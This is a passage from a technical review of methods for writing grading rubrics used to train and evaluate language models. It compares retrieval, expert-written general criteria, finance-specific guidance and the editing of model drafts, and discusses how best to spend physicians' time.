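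Fine-tuning made the rubrics' wording more like the physicians' but their meaning less like it, whereas in the Meta project it clearly helped. One possible reason for the difference is that rubrics about instructions mostly restate the request, which a model can learn by imitation, while medical rubrics need facts that vary from question to question. The models and training methods also differed. GRPO rewarded the rubric-writing model partly for similarity to the physicians' rubrics, and the model's rubrics became more similar to theirs but agreed less with the physicians' scores.

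Examples may help partly by preventing a simple formatting error. One user was in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Five of the ten criteria in the rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote from the question alone give negative points for good behaviour, such as −5 for "avoids suggesting any home management". An answer that did everything right would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score 0. The rubric written with retrieved examples has this error in only one of its twelve criteria.

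The error seems common. Physician-written answers averaged −0.035 on rubrics written from the question alone, compared with 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics. A clearer prompt or an automatic check might fix the error without expert rubrics.

Retrieval also improved the content, reducing the share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the generated rubric from 56.4% to 41.2%. But the rubrics became more repetitive. In the childbirth example, the same advice counts twice because one criterion rewards telling the user to get to a better-equipped hospital if complications arise and another penalises leaving this out. Neither generated rubric mentions a prolapsed umbilical cord, an emergency that appears in two of the physicians' criteria.

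A small pool of examples may be enough. ResearchRubrics has only 101 tasks, and retrieving five rubrics from the other 100 raised similarity from 0.514 to 0.576. With reasoning switched on, however, similarity reached only 0.523.

The agreement scores are weak evidence of how well these rubrics would work in training. They are based on one answer to each of 300 questions, whereas GRPO needs a rubric that ranks several answers to the same question. The researchers didn't train a policy on any of these rubrics.

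### General criteria written once

In *APTER*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies with rubrics derived from general criteria. Practising physicians wrote 50 of these criteria for medicine, and doctoral students wrote 103 for maths. For each question, a model selects the relevant criteria and turns them into specific ones, and other models then check and revise the result. CheckEval, which had the highest recall on RubricBench, also starts from general criteria written by people.

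The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same questions with different rubrics:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench (500 questions) | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.4 | 23.3 | 84.3 | 55.9 |
| Rubrics supplied with the training data | 47.3 | 33.0 | 89.7 | 57.6 |
| From experts' criteria, before revision | 48.2 | 36.7 | 86.9 | 56.1 |
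| From experts' criteria, after revision | 50.5 | 41.6 | 90.9 | 59.0 |

The finished rubrics beat those supplied with the data by 3.3 points on HealthBench and 8.7 on AIME 2024, a maths competition with only 30 problems. Before the models revised them, the rubrics led by only 0.9 points on HealthBench and did worse on two of the three maths tests. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the revision, which might also have improved the supplied rubrics. The supplied rubrics came from other projects, so the quality of the models that wrote them may also explain some of the difference.

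Another advantage of general criteria is that correcting one can improve every later rubric that uses it. Experts in this project inspect cases where they disagree with the judge and decide whether the fault lies in the answer, the verdict, the specific rubric or the general criterion behind it.

### Guidance for finding the right values

A general criterion can require a model to check a company's debt, but it can't supply the figure. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in finance, where the right figure also depends on the date. Experts write guidance on which evidence to accept, how to calculate values and how to distribute points. Models draft criteria for 200 types of task, and experts only screen the list for problems and duplicates.

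For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol looks up or calculates the expected values. Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and repeats the calculations, and a program rejects any rubric that breaks the rules. If the models can't produce a valid rubric, a person steps in.

The researchers compared the results with expert-written rubrics from three benchmarks. They scored answers from eight models with both rubrics and measured Kendall's tau. They also counted how many of the experts' criteria the generated rubric contained with the same expected value:

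| Benchmark | Tau, FinAutoRubric | Tau, best other method | Criteria matched, FinAutoRubric (%) | Criteria matched, best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.616 | 0.522 | 60.8 | 32.5 |
| FrontierFinance | 0.510 | 0.536 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.678 | 0.620 | 80.8 | 46.4 |

FinAutoRubric's differences in tau from the best other method are all within the margin of error, though only barely on BigFinanceBench. Its lead in matched criteria is much larger. Criteria from other methods often covered the right topic but left out the value. When the researchers ignored values, the Qworld method covered 91.8% of the experts' criteria on BigFinanceBench, compared with 77.7% for FinAutoRubric. But an answer with the wrong debt ratio would still meet a criterion that only requires it to give a debt ratio.

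The models' research and checking seem to matter more than the list of task types. Removing the list lowered tau on BigFinanceBench from 0.616 to 0.581 and the share of matched criteria from 60.8% to 56.0%. Removing the reviews lowered tau to 0.523 and the share of matched criteria to 41.9%. No test removed all the expert guidance, so its total contribution is unknown.

Three in-house analysts also compared the generated rubrics with the experts' for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred to grade with the generated rubric 107 times and the expert's 21 times, with 7 ties. Three of the expert rubrics contained factual errors, including a claim that revenue had fallen in two Intel divisions when it had grown in both.

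Questions from in-house analysts had also shaped the list of task types, so the reviewers' idea of a good rubric may have matched the one built into the method. But two of the three reviewers made the same choice on only 28 of the 45 questions. One of them wanted most of the points on the final answer, while the other wanted credit for each step. All three objected to a generated rubric that gave half its points to a new chief executive's name and start date, when the question was mostly about the share price.

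Lee and colleagues didn't use the rubrics for training. Doing so could be slow, since the writer can take up to an hour per question and the reviewers up to 50 minutes. For 20,000 questions, that could take up to about 37,000 hours of model time, although many questions could run in parallel.

### Correcting a model's drafts

The best evidence that editing helps in training comes from Lyu and colleagues. Their policy scored 4.1 points higher on HealthBench when trained with rubrics that physicians had revised than with GPT-5.1's drafts. Two studies of software tasks describe in more detail what editors change.

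In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for judging fixes to each of 50 software bugs, given the bug report and a correct fix. One developer edited each draft and another checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, and the median edit amounted to 14% of the text.

Editors mostly deleted text, removing some from 39 rubrics. They reworded text in 14 and added something in only 3. In 31 rubrics they removed unnecessary demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In 10 they loosened criteria that accepted only fixes like the reference, which was also the problem with the bicarbonate rubric.

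With the edited rubrics, a model judge agreed more closely with people about which of 115 fixes were valid. Kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.57, and the share of valid fixes that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 93%. However, the people had also judged the fixes using the edited rubrics, which gave those rubrics an advantage over the drafts.

*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) required much heavier editing. Models drafted rubrics for 120 PowerPoint tasks, and six experts spent about 150 hours revising them, or 75 minutes per rubric. More than 81% of the drafts needed fixing. The editing took so long partly because the rubrics include programs that inspect the slides. In a test on 30 tasks, the edited rubrics' scores agreed well with people's ratings (tau = 0.77), but the researchers didn't test the unedited drafts. They say the need for editing is an obstacle to using such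 rubrics in reinforcement learning.

Neither study measured whether editing is faster than writing from scratch. Tkachenko and colleagues expect "enormous time-savings", but this is part of a recommendation, not an experimental result. PPT-EVAL's 75 minutes is over four times the clinicians' average per accepted rubric, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

### Do editors notice what is missing?

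Shi and colleagues take the rarity of additions to mean that the drafts contained too much rather than too little. Additions may instead be rare because people who read a plausible draft don't think of what it leaves out. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because a requirement missing from the edited rubric could also be missing from the decisions people made using it. Developers could test this by writing a rubric without seeing the draft and comparing it with the edited version.

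The PowerPoint editors found omissions in the draft rubrics. One task asked for slide content in three columns, including a new column on the difference between two kinds of eye condition. The draft checked only that the slide used a three-column layout, so an editor added checks for the content. The editors also tested their rubrics on attempts at different stages of completion. This may have helped, because a bad attempt that gets full marks exposes a gap that is easy to miss when just reading the rubric.

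Even a careful editor may produce a rubric that another expert would reject. Before the main study, three Google developers each wrote rubrics for five bugs and judged 52 fixes. Their verdicts agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.31. When two developers used the same rubric, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. When one developer judged the fixes twice, once with their own rubric and once with a colleague's, kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49. Changing the rubric therefore seems to have affected the verdicts more than changing the person. This is direct evidence that experts' rubrics can differ considerably, although it comes from only five bugs and three developers.

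### Where does an expert hour go furthest?

No experiment has compared these uses of expert time with the same number of hours. Suppose a developer has 20,000 medical prompts and 100 hours of physicians' time:

| Use of the 100 hours | Time per item | Prompts covered directly | Measured gain on HealthBench when all prompts were covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubrics | 17.7 minutes (measured) | 339 (1.7%) | 2.8 points |
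| Reference answers | 10 minutes (assumed) | 600 (3%) | 3.9 points |
| Review of drafts | 3 minutes (assumed) | 2,000 (10%) | 4.1 points |
| General criteria | 2 hours (assumed) | 20,000 (100%) | 3.3 points |

The gains come from experiments with different models, judges and rubric writers, so they don't show which use of expert work is best when experts can cover every prompt. The review figure is also generous, because two physicians checked each rubric in that experiment, while three minutes would probably allow only a quick look.

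But if the benefit is roughly proportional to the share of prompts covered, 100 hours of reviewing would add about 0.4 points, and 100 hours of writing reference answers about 0.1. General criteria could add much more because a set of 50 can be used for every prompt. Even if the physicians' criteria added only the 0.9 points measured before revision, that would be more than twice the estimate for reviewing.

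Whole rubrics are also more useful if a model can use them as examples. The 339 rubrics could serve this purpose for the other prompts, and *RubricRAG* found some benefit with a pool of only 100. It might be sensible to spend about half the time on general criteria and 30 hours on roughly 100 varied rubrics to use as examples. This split is a judgement, since nobody has tested whether the two benefits add together.

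Experts could spend the remaining 20 hours on prompts where a mistake would be dangerous. For a question about a drug, a physician may need to supply only the range of safe doses, not a full answer or rubric. This would fix the most serious problem in the bicarbonate rubric and would probably take a few minutes.

Disagreement between models can help find other prompts that need attention, as it did for the faulty spreadsheet rubrics. But it won't reveal mistakes that all the models share, so physicians should also check some prompts chosen at random.
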